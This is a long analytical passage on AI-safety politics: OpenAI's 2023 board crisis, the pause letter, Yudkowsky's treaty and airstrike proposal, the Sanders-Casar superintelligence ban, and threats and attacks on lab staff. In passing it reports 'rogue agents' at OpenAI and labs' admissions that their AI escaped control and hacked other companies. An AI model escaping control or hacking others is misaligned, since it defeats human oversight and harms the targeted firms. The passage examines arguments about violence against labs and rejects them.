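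Altman reportedly told Toner that the paper could cause trouble while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. According to Toner, he then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. In her account, the paper mattered because of how Altman responded to it. The attempt also threatened the majority against him, since the vote would have been three to three if an ally of his had taken her seat.

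Toner's account is plausible, but it also means she had a personal reason to vote to fire Altman, because he was trying to remove her from the board. People in that position often find it hard to separate their grievances from their duties, whatever they think about superintelligence.

### "Consistent with the mission"

After the firing, executives warned that OpenAI could be destroyed, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was in the meeting, testified that he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". The remark did the directors more harm than any other, and the employees who threatened to quit cited it in their letter.

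Toner hasn't disowned the idea. In the interview Robison describes, she recalled an OpenAI lawyer telling her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately. She saw this as intimidation. She said that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission".

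She was right in the literal sense. OpenAI was a charity with a purpose, and it had promised in its charter to stop competing with a safer rival in some circumstances. A director who thought the company's end could never serve that purpose would have been treating it like any other business. Sutskever also accepted the principle. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, but that it was "definitely" no in November 2023.

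The employees still had good reason to be alarmed. They had heard no specific charge against Altman, and now a director appeared willing to lose the whole organisation. Toner's remark helps explain why the directors held out over the weekend, but it can't show why they fired him, since she made it afterwards and in answer to a threat. Most boards would have treated the probable loss of the company as a decisive reason to give way. Toner weighed it against something she thought more important, which clearly reflects the influence of the mission and the ideas behind it.

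### The call with Anthropic

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that the trial confirmed the meeting. The directors' goal for the meeting is disputed.

Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was very unhappy about the talks, which ended almost at once. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive.

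After the deposition became public in November 2025, Toner wrote that she wasn't the person who made the call happen, and she disputed Sutskever's recollection that other directors supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* reproduces her reply. Mowshowitz finds her highly credible. Sutskever was under oath and she wasn't, but he was recalling a frantic weekend almost two years later, and he had said he didn't know who made the first approach. Without a record of the call, outsiders can't tell who is right.

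If Sutskever's memory is accurate, the accusers have a better case than their articles made in 2023. At least some directors would have been willing to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, a competitor that effective altruists had helped to fund and whose caution Toner had just praised in print. But the charter provides another explanation, since it committed OpenAI to helping a safer rival under certain conditions. The timing also suggests that the directors hadn't planned a merger, because if they had fired Altman for that purpose, they would presumably have asked about the practical obstacles beforehand. Sutskever had also pushed for the firing, and he hated the idea of a merger.

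OpenAI's lawyers suggested a closer connection. At the deposition, Sarah Eddy, who represented the company, asked Sutskever about a series of relationships. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, which was associated with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, and she and her brother Dario are both at Anthropic. Eddy then turned to the paper that had praised the company. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's time at Open Philanthropy, and he wasn't sure whether Karnofsky worked for Anthropic. (He joined in January 2025, more than a year after the firing.)

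These relationships show that Toner had easy access to Anthropic's leaders. Karnofsky had also invited her to take over his seat on OpenAI's board, so the connection went beyond a shared employer. A careful board would have discussed such ties openly before it talked about a merger. But the ties don't show that anyone at Open Philanthropy or Anthropic asked her to act against Altman, or that she stood to gain if he left.

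Other directors had similar links to Anthropic. D'Angelo sat on the board of Asana, whose co-founder Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Sutskever had worked with both Amodeis at OpenAI, a more direct link than any of Toner's that Eddy raised, yet by his own account he was the director most opposed to joining them. It would have been difficult to find a director with no link to Anthropic among people who had built the same few organisations together.

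### Who put OpenAI in danger

The firing started the crisis, but the threat of collapse came from employees and investors. OpenAI still had its models, customers and computers on the Friday evening. It nearly emptied out because almost all its staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

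*OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, published in Scientific American, blames the investors, arguing that extremely rich people "defanged" a nonprofit because they disliked one of its personnel decisions. Jury testimony from Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who now works for Musk, suggests how much power Microsoft thought it had. She recalled Satya Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

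The directors were partly responsible for the crisis, even if the investors were also to blame. They had known for years that OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers and that its staff held valuable shares, so they should have expected Microsoft and the staff to react when they fired a popular chief executive. They had a legal right to fire him, but they should not have done so with so little thought about what would follow.

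Effective altruism is harder to blame for the board's lack of preparation. Lovely observed that D'Angelo and Sutskever, half of the people who fired Altman, held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. He thought it implausible that the other two, Toner and McCauley, had made them insular. Sutskever's complaint about inexperience may apply to Toner and McCauley, but he didn't foresee the revolt either.

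### Whether insiders can govern a lab

Jaan Tallinn, who had put millions into effective altruist charities and AI companies, including Anthropic, told Semafor during the crisis that it showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended". Of the conclusions drawn from the crisis, this was the most damaging to the strategy of working from inside AI labs. Tallinn was still confused about what had happened, but he noted that traders on a prediction market expected the crisis to increase the danger from AI.

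He argued that a company's promise to obey a board whose first duty is to humanity may not hold when employees, investors and the chief executive all want something else. He wasn't saying that the directors had been wrong to distrust Altman. Toner and McCauley expressed a similar view in an Economist article that Hetzner quotes. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". That conclusion reflects better on them than the alternative, that they mishandled a workable system.

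Mowshowitz thinks the directors had very good reasons for the firing but executed it badly, because they were afraid to explain themselves and because Sutskever and Murati wouldn't explain either. He believes that if they had been open from the start, the firing would have succeeded and Murati could have been chief executive. Some effective altruists drew a similar lesson on their forum. One had spoken to OpenAI employees and was fairly convinced that they knew no more than everyone else, and that this was one of their main frustrations.

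Murati's testimony supports part of this. She said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and that Altman continued to avoid decisions and tell people what they wanted to hear after he came back. The board would have been in a much stronger position if it had won her over beforehand with the evidence, which she had largely supplied. But she wanted Altman to stay, and nobody knows whether better preparation would have changed her mind.

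The directors also had a reason for preparing so little. Sutskever believed that if Altman learned of the discussions he would make them disappear, so the directors couldn't safely interview his staff, warn Microsoft or recruit a successor. A better board might have taken more of those risks. But Altman would still have had a large following, Microsoft could still have employed everyone who left, and employees would still have had a financial interest in their shares, however well the board explained its decision.

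Lovely compared the episode with one five years earlier at Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. In April 2018, early employees aligned with effective altruism tried to force Bankman-Fried out over dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They had no power to remove him, so they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a trustee of the American branch. He stayed on its board until 2019. At OpenAI, people from the same movement had the formal power to remove a chief executive they distrusted and used it, but they couldn't make the removal last. The comparison supports Tallinn's lesson more than Mowshowitz's, but two cases are very few, and OpenAI's directors made enough mistakes that a competent attempt might have gone differently.

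## The public campaign to stop superintelligence

Eight months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, people who shared some of the directors' fears appealed to the public. On 29 March 2023 the press reported an open letter asking every AI lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, organised the letter. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

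The signers asked for less than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that it didn't want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale. It wanted labs to spend the six-month pause agreeing on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and more public money for safety research.

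No leading lab paused. A year later, when more than 30,000 people had signed, Aguirre (2024), writing for the institute in *The Pause Letter*, credited the letter with starting a global debate. That seems fair, but signing committed people to very little. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed.

### What Yudkowsky proposed instead

Yudkowsky didn't sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote in TIME that the pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. Getting from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4 had taken more than sixty years, and he thought making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. Friends had also told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to say that maybe we shouldn't build superintelligence. He found this saner than anything he had heard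 from the industry in twenty years, and thought these people deserved to hear what stopping would take.

Yudkowsky's plan starts with an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He might allow AIs trained only on problems in biology, and not on text from the internet, but he would drop that exception if it caused any difficulty.

Governments would then shut down large GPU clusters and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would have to keep lowering the limit because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. For example, if better methods halved the computing power needed each year, after ten years a developer could stay under a fixed limit and still build an AI that would originally have required about a thousand times that limit.

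Governments would track every GPU sold so that no one could assemble a cluster in secret. They would make agreements with one another to keep the work from moving abroad. If the United States went first, it would have to convince China that it wasn't looking for an advantage. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

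MIRI's governance researchers turned this outline into a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the limit would be about a twentieth of the ceiling accepted in the 2023 letter. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip in 2023), a number that a university department can afford, would have to register them and keep them where inspectors could check their use.

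The draft would also prohibit research into more efficient training methods, since a good enough method would make any limit on computing power ineffective. This is a serious drawback, because governments would have to police ideas as well as computing facilities, and much of the research is ordinary computer science.

### The airstrike sentence

People remember the TIME article mainly for the airstrike. Vice chose the most alarming reading for its headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs. Two days later he explained that he hadn't proposed using nuclear weapons, and that he meant the allies should bomb the data centre with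 conventional weapons even if its owner had threatened nuclear retaliation.

He was so explicit because he thought that announcing the policy in advance would make a war that neither side expected less likely. In his example, Britain, America and China believe that a Russian data centre might kill everyone, and would attack it whatever Russia threatened. If Russia thought they were bluffing, it might build the data centre and threaten nuclear retaliation, and the two sides could end up at war. This is ordinary deterrence theory, and the argument holds even if the allies are wrong about the AI.

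Whether the allies should actually attack depends heavily on how dangerous they think the data centre is. Suppose a strike has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war, and the war would kill half of humanity. The expected loss is then 10% of everyone alive, so on a simple count of lives the strike is worthwhile only if the data centre has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction. To Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction nearly certain, the answer is obvious. To someone who puts the risk from one particular data centre at 1%, the strike is a catastrophe. (The count leaves out future generations, which favours striking, and the possibility that the intelligence is wrong, which favours waiting.)

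Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* drew a different conclusion from his certainty. The writer had never quite believed anti-abortion campaigners who called abortion murder. If a factory down the road were killing babies, the writer asked, "why weren't you planting pipe bombs too?" On this view, anyone who sincerely expects AI to kill everyone should be ready to attack the labs, and those who aren't can't really believe it.

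Yudkowsky had already answered that a law differs from a private attack. Governments ultimately back all laws with force, and he thought it was honest to say so. But he said, as an example, that he doesn't endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces housing rules Yudkowsky considers wrong, and he thinks a gunman who claimed the councillor had been violent first would be misusing the word. He added that calling a proposed treaty "violence" might itself encourage terrorism.

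Yudkowsky's view of the danger also gives a practical reason not to attack labs. If a superintelligence from any lab would kill everyone, destroying one building would leave the danger roughly where it was and make it harder for governments to agree on anything, including a treaty that could cover every lab.

The distinction is less clear when the target is in a country that never signed the agreement. Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A commenter on a copy of the TIME article on the Effective Altruism Forum supported that raid but pointed out that it had broken international law and that no treaty had authorised it. The commenter added that governments never agreed to bomb suspected reactors, yet nuclear weapons spread much less than many experts had feared. Yudkowsky conceded that his policy would be extraordinary. Governments would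 still make the decision, after public argument, but its legality would be doubtful.

### The book and its public

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. Its first part explains the argument that AI would cause human extinction, its second tells the story of the fictional AI Sable, and its third discusses what to do. According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believed the public was tired of cautious, focus-grouped messages and might turn against AI if someone made the case without hedging.

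The book found readers well outside the community. Yudkowsky and colleagues list Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among those who praised it, and say that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. They also call it an instant bestseller. It reached the New York Times list, but the list reflects how a book sold against others that week and is weak evidence of how many people it persuaded.

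The same three writers reviewed the book's first year in September 2026, while giving away 1,000 electronic copies. Besides the rogue agents at OpenAI, they pointed to programming agents that could do hours of work alone, and to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability they compared to a nation state's. In April Anthropic had started a project to prevent the security crisis such a model might cause. These developments make powerful AI look nearer and harder to control than it did when the book appeared, but they can't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

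Polls suggest the public was sympathetic before the book existed. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported the six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults as part of its campaign and published it in October 2025. A combined 64% said either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe or that it should never be developed. Neither poll included questions about what respondents would give up or whether they would risk a war.

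The institute published the poll alongside a new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, over three times as many as had signed the 2023 letter, even though the new statement called for much more. By then the campaign had united people with little else in common, and the signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon and Prince Harry.

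### Bernie Sanders's bill

Members of Congress took up milder measures first. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most powerful models to government testing and fine those who didn't comply at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, went further on 25 March 2026 with a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). Both bills went to the Senate's commerce committee.

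On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders justified the ban partly on the grounds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said they would halt or delay development if their models became too dangerous, and had all since admitted that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies.

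The two sponsors published the text on 23 September. It has three main parts:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy a superintelligence, or a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
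- **A temporary pause.** Labs would stop developing advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, they would submit their plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing anything.
- **Penalties.** Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", in other words dissolution.

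Sanders wants something different from Yudkowsky. Under his plan, labs could resume building advanced models under licence, whereas Yudkowsky would shut down their computing clusters. Sanders would also act first in the United States and tell the government to seek international agreements, and he does not mention airstrikes. He talks about "Big Tech oligarchs" as much as about extinction.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is a serious drafting problem because the standard is much lower than outperforming the best humans, and the leading models of 2026 arguably already meet it.

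Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the precursor traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors' own press release said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". So the bill would outlaw models that people already use, though Casar has said it wouldn't pause all AI. The bill also punishes reckless violations, not just deliberate ones. Reason is a libertarian magazine that would dislike almost any such law, but its objection rests on the bill's wording, which the sponsors could fix.

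Some employees of the labs endorsed the bill anyway. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought the result could be wonderful or terrible and didn't want anyone "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns about the same dangers, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach".

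Sanders has introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493. It has very little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before that Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar said on a podcast that the new Congress should consider a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research.

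### Enforcement and China

Sceptics doubt that anyone could enforce a worldwide halt. GPUs are small, millions of them already exist, and a trained model is a file that someone can copy. *Today might be my last birthday*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that only a few companies can make the necessary hardware, so the United States and China could control the supply together even if the United States couldn't do it alone. That is plausible for new chips, because one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer produces most of those chips.

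Chips already sold are harder to control. Another commenter under the TIME article suspected that people could assemble old GPUs from gaming computers and cryptocurrency farms into training clusters, and wondered whether Nvidia and AMD could disable them with a software update. Such a hidden cluster would be slow and use a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for. Governments could probably delay a determined country by years, but they would have much more trouble maintaining a halt for decades, as the computing needed to build something dangerous fell.

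A halt that binds only one side might also give the other the lead. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was well ahead of China and would stay there. Yudkowsky thinks nobody would win, because a superintelligence would kill its owners too. But if alignment turns out to be manageable, a country that stopped alone could lose a great deal, and leaders who are unsure have to consider both possibilities.

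Yudkowsky wants the halt to cover China from the beginning, so this objection applies less to him than to Sanders and Casar, who would pause American labs before any agreement existed. Casar replies that no other industry gets to set its own rules according to its own appetite for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address foreign competition. Steinhauser has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Representative Ro Khanna has asked for basic inspections and safety standards agreed with China. Inspections would help even governments that never agree to a ban, since each side could check what the other was doing.

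### Staking credibility on one forecast

Campaigners who say that superintelligence will kill everyone can't cite a past case as evidence. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, in which Barnett and colleagues faulted the book for its lack of evidence, makes this its main complaint. If the world survives another year, Yudkowsky can say that nobody has built a superintelligence yet. The only direct test of the forecast is to build one, and if he is right, nobody would survive to record the result.

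Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari compares this to Malthus's prediction of mass starvation and the panic over computers failing in the year 2000, but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

Yudkowsky's confidence deserves less weight because of his old mistake, but that doesn't justify ignoring arguments that Hinton and Bengio find worrying on other grounds. Some steps in the argument can also be tested before a catastrophe, as OpenAI's rogue agents showed. The campaign would struggle if AI became much stronger over several years without further incidents. Voters might then also stop listening to people who ask for less drastic measures. Yudkowsky has little reason to consider that risk because he expects no second chance.

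### The counter-campaign

The movement to speed up AI is older than the pause letter. A few pseudonymous Twitter users founded "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in 2022, a name that parodies effective altruism. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Accelerationists think technology and free markets have done more for people than caution has, and that central control of AI is more dangerous than AI itself. Marc Andreessen brought the idea to a wider audience in October 2023 with a manifesto in which he called deaths that faster AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

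Large political donations came later. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

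AI companies would probably have spent this money even if Yudkowsky had never written for TIME. The book can't have provoked the spending, because it came out a month after Leading the Future was launched. The earlier alarm may have helped to unite the donors, and a call for airstrikes certainly gave them an easy way to describe their opponents. But Bores had proposed reporting rules, and companies often fight rules that cost them money. Cryptocurrency firms had far less at stake than AI companies, and no one claimed that their products threatened human survival, yet they had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections through a similar committee, Fairshake.

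Some opponents make nearly the opposite accusation, that the alarm helps the leading labs. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes their argument that fear excites investors and leads to regulation that makes it too expensive for new companies to compete. Economists call this regulatory capture. A licensing department like the one Sanders wants could have that effect, since OpenAI can afford more lawyers than a startup. His ban, as drafted, would not, because the leading labs' models would be among the first to become illegal.

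## Threats and violence against lab staff

Critics of the campaign against superintelligence also accuse it of putting people in physical danger. Their main example is the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Another relevant case occurred five months earlier, when a protest group called the police about one of its own founders.

### Stop AI reports its co-founder

Stop AI formed in Oakland, California, in 2024 and wants a ban on AGI. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices without violence, and police have arrested some of them for it. When members of the group were on trial in November 2025, the San Francisco public defender's office served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event.

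Late that year Stop AI expelled its co-founder Sam Kirchner. One of the group's leaders said Kirchner had punched him in a disagreement about the organisation. Kirchner disappeared within days of his expulsion. Stop AI feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told employees not to show their badges or wear its logo outside. No attack came, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, so the public has heard very little of his side.

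Critics can fairly point out that a movement warning of imminent extinction had attracted someone whose colleagues thought he might be dangerous. But those colleagues reported him to the company they were trying to shut down, even though they knew the report would embarrass them. They would have had little reason to do that if they secretly welcomed violence.

### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit incendiary device at Altman's property in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a gate and injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff there said he had threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to the FBI affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026).

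California has brought eight charges against him, including two counts of attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that covers incendiary devices in federal law.

The best evidence of a motive is a document officers say they found on him. In the first part, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he named people who run or fund AI companies. The second part was about "our impending extinction". He also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example and show that he was "fully sincere". This is uncomfortably close to the taunt in Pirate Wires that anyone who really expects AI to kill everyone should be ready to attack the labs.

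He also seems to have picked up ideas other than extinction. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, links to the newspaper's earlier report that he had written online messages calling for "Luigi-ing" technology executives. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. That killing had nothing to do with AI, and some people had treated Mangione as a hero for it.

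The affidavit doesn't connect Moreno-Gama to any organisation or mention an accomplice, but police did consider whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes their attempts to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and a helper wouldn't necessarily have belonged to a protest group. Anyone can read or join an online forum about AI risk. If he spent time in one, that might explain where he encountered the ideas, but it wouldn't show that anybody there encouraged him to act on them.

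PauseAI condemned this attack, and some of the anti-AI public celebrated it. Yudkowsky had already rejected private violence in 2023, when he defended his call for airstrikes.

### Planning and psychosis

At Moreno-Gama's first court appearance, deputy public defender Diamond Ward said he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She also said he has autism, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*. Autism by itself does nothing to explain an attack like this, and the claim of psychosis matters much more.

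Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home will remain* covers a bail hearing in May. Ward described the suspect as a community college student who worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record. Ward said he had sought treatment for problems that included psychosis, started seeing a psychiatrist in February and received more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, replied that he had planned the attack for weeks and had driven from Texas with a gun. She also complained that most of the doctor's report she had received was blacked out. Ward said the defence didn't have to hand over more until thirty days before trial.

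Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill" but kept him in custody as a danger to the public. Both lawyers could be right about the facts, since a person with a delusion can spend weeks planning around it. The planning therefore makes Moreno-Gama seem more dangerous, but it doesn't show that he was mentally well.

At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which lets a California judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. His lawyers had sought this in June, but ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that they were no longer pursuing it for the time being. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for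 19 August, when the prosecution must show that it has enough evidence for a trial. The federal charges were still pending.

If Ward is right, extinction may have been the subject of the man's delusion more than its cause. Someone in the same state thirty years ago might have fixed on something else. That would weaken the case against the campaigners, but only partly, because a message that reaches millions will reach some people who are psychotic, and anyone who spreads an alarming message can foresee that.

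### Threats with other motives

A shooting near Altman's home soon after the firebombing added to the alarm, but no motive has been established, so it isn't evidence about anyone's rhetoric. The threats at Anthropic are more informative because police sometimes recorded a reason for them.

On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee, carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, though he may have meant it as a threat. Nobody was hurt and police made no arrest. Ellis and colleagues report that in the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for something he believed the company had stolen.

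By early December, Anthropic had reported threats to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of the reports involved threats made in conversations with its chatbot Claude or its customer support service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which relays another newspaper's review of police records. In June, a man in Oklahoma wrote that he would come to the office with a pistol because he wanted a refund and couldn't reach a human. In July, a user threatened to bomb the headquarters. When asked about the threat months later, the user complained that AI harms neurodivergent people.

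In August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later said he had been joking. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) reports that police had not arrested him by 4 September. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes another threat, made against Anthropic's headquarters by a man in South Korea. Police visited him and found nothing dangerous.

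Where these reports give a motive, it is a refund, an alleged theft, harm to neurodivergent people or a bad joke. Nobody in them is known to have said that AI would end humanity. So few cases can't establish how common each motive is, but they show that a threat against an AI company can be unrelated to Yudkowsky's arguments.

The number of police reports is also a poor measure of danger. Anthropic now routinely reports threats to police departments around the country, and The American Prospect quotes it describing a "person-of-interest process" for tracking worrying individuals over time. Anthropic has reported messages even when its own security staff doubted they were credible. A company with that policy will file more reports than one that waits for a credible plot, even if both receive the same threats. Still, Ellis and colleagues found that violent rhetoric and threats were rising across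 the industry, and that executives at companies of all sizes were reconsidering their security.

Most of the public's unhappiness about AI comes from everyday concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported after the attack on Altman that a majority of Americans are pessimistic about AI's future effects, generally because they worry about automation at work or damage to human relationships. Data centres also provoke local opposition. In San Jose, for example, residents pressed the city council for health and climate safeguards. Someone who expects to lose a job or dreads a data centre nearby can be furious with an AI company without believing that it will kill anyone.

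### How a warning might lead to violence

Three days after the firebombing, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI and its effects on society, but she didn't say whose rhetoric she meant.

The case against the extinction campaign starts from a moral rule that most people accept. You may use proportionate force against someone who is about to kill innocent people if nothing less will stop them. If a company really were about to kill eight billion people, almost any force would look proportionate. Campaigners also tell their audience that time is short and that governments probably won't act, which makes force look necessary. A listener could therefore conclude that violence is justified even if no campaigner mentions it.

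But the rule permits force only if it would prevent the harm, and Yudkowsky himself holds that attacking one lab would leave the danger in place and make a treaty less likely. Suppose a treaty has a 5% chance of saving everyone, and violence by its supporters cuts that to 4%. For someone who expects extinction otherwise, the attack adds about 80 million expected deaths, or 1% of humanity, so the huge stakes that seem to justify violence are an equally strong reason against it.

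That reply works for people who accept Yudkowsky's view of the race. It is less convincing to someone who thinks one attack might frighten the industry into stopping, and probably not convincing at all to someone in a psychotic episode. So the movement also needs a plain rule against violence that doesn't depend on anyone's calculation of the consequences. Yudkowsky's warning against desperate schemes in "Death with Dignity" comes close to one.

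Another reply is that warning people about a danger is different from inciting them to attack whoever causes it. Nothing in Yudkowsky's book comes close to incitement under American law. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. If AI might kill everyone, the public has an interest in being told, even though a frightened person might react violently.

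The heads of the labs have said much the same thing as their critics. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman wrote in 2015 that if humans are no longer the fittest species, "we may go away", and that he later compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. If describing AI as a threat to human survival incites violence, Altman's own statements have been inciting it against him for over a decade. But the campaigners' version, unlike Altman's, gives an angry person someone to blame, because they say his company is bringing extinction about, while he presents it as a risk the company is working to avoid.

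### What research on political speech suggests

Researchers have studied hostile political speech much more than warnings about technology. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages with or without mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence mainly among people with aggressive personalities. But Kalmoe measured attitudes, and very few people who approve of violence in a survey ever commit it.

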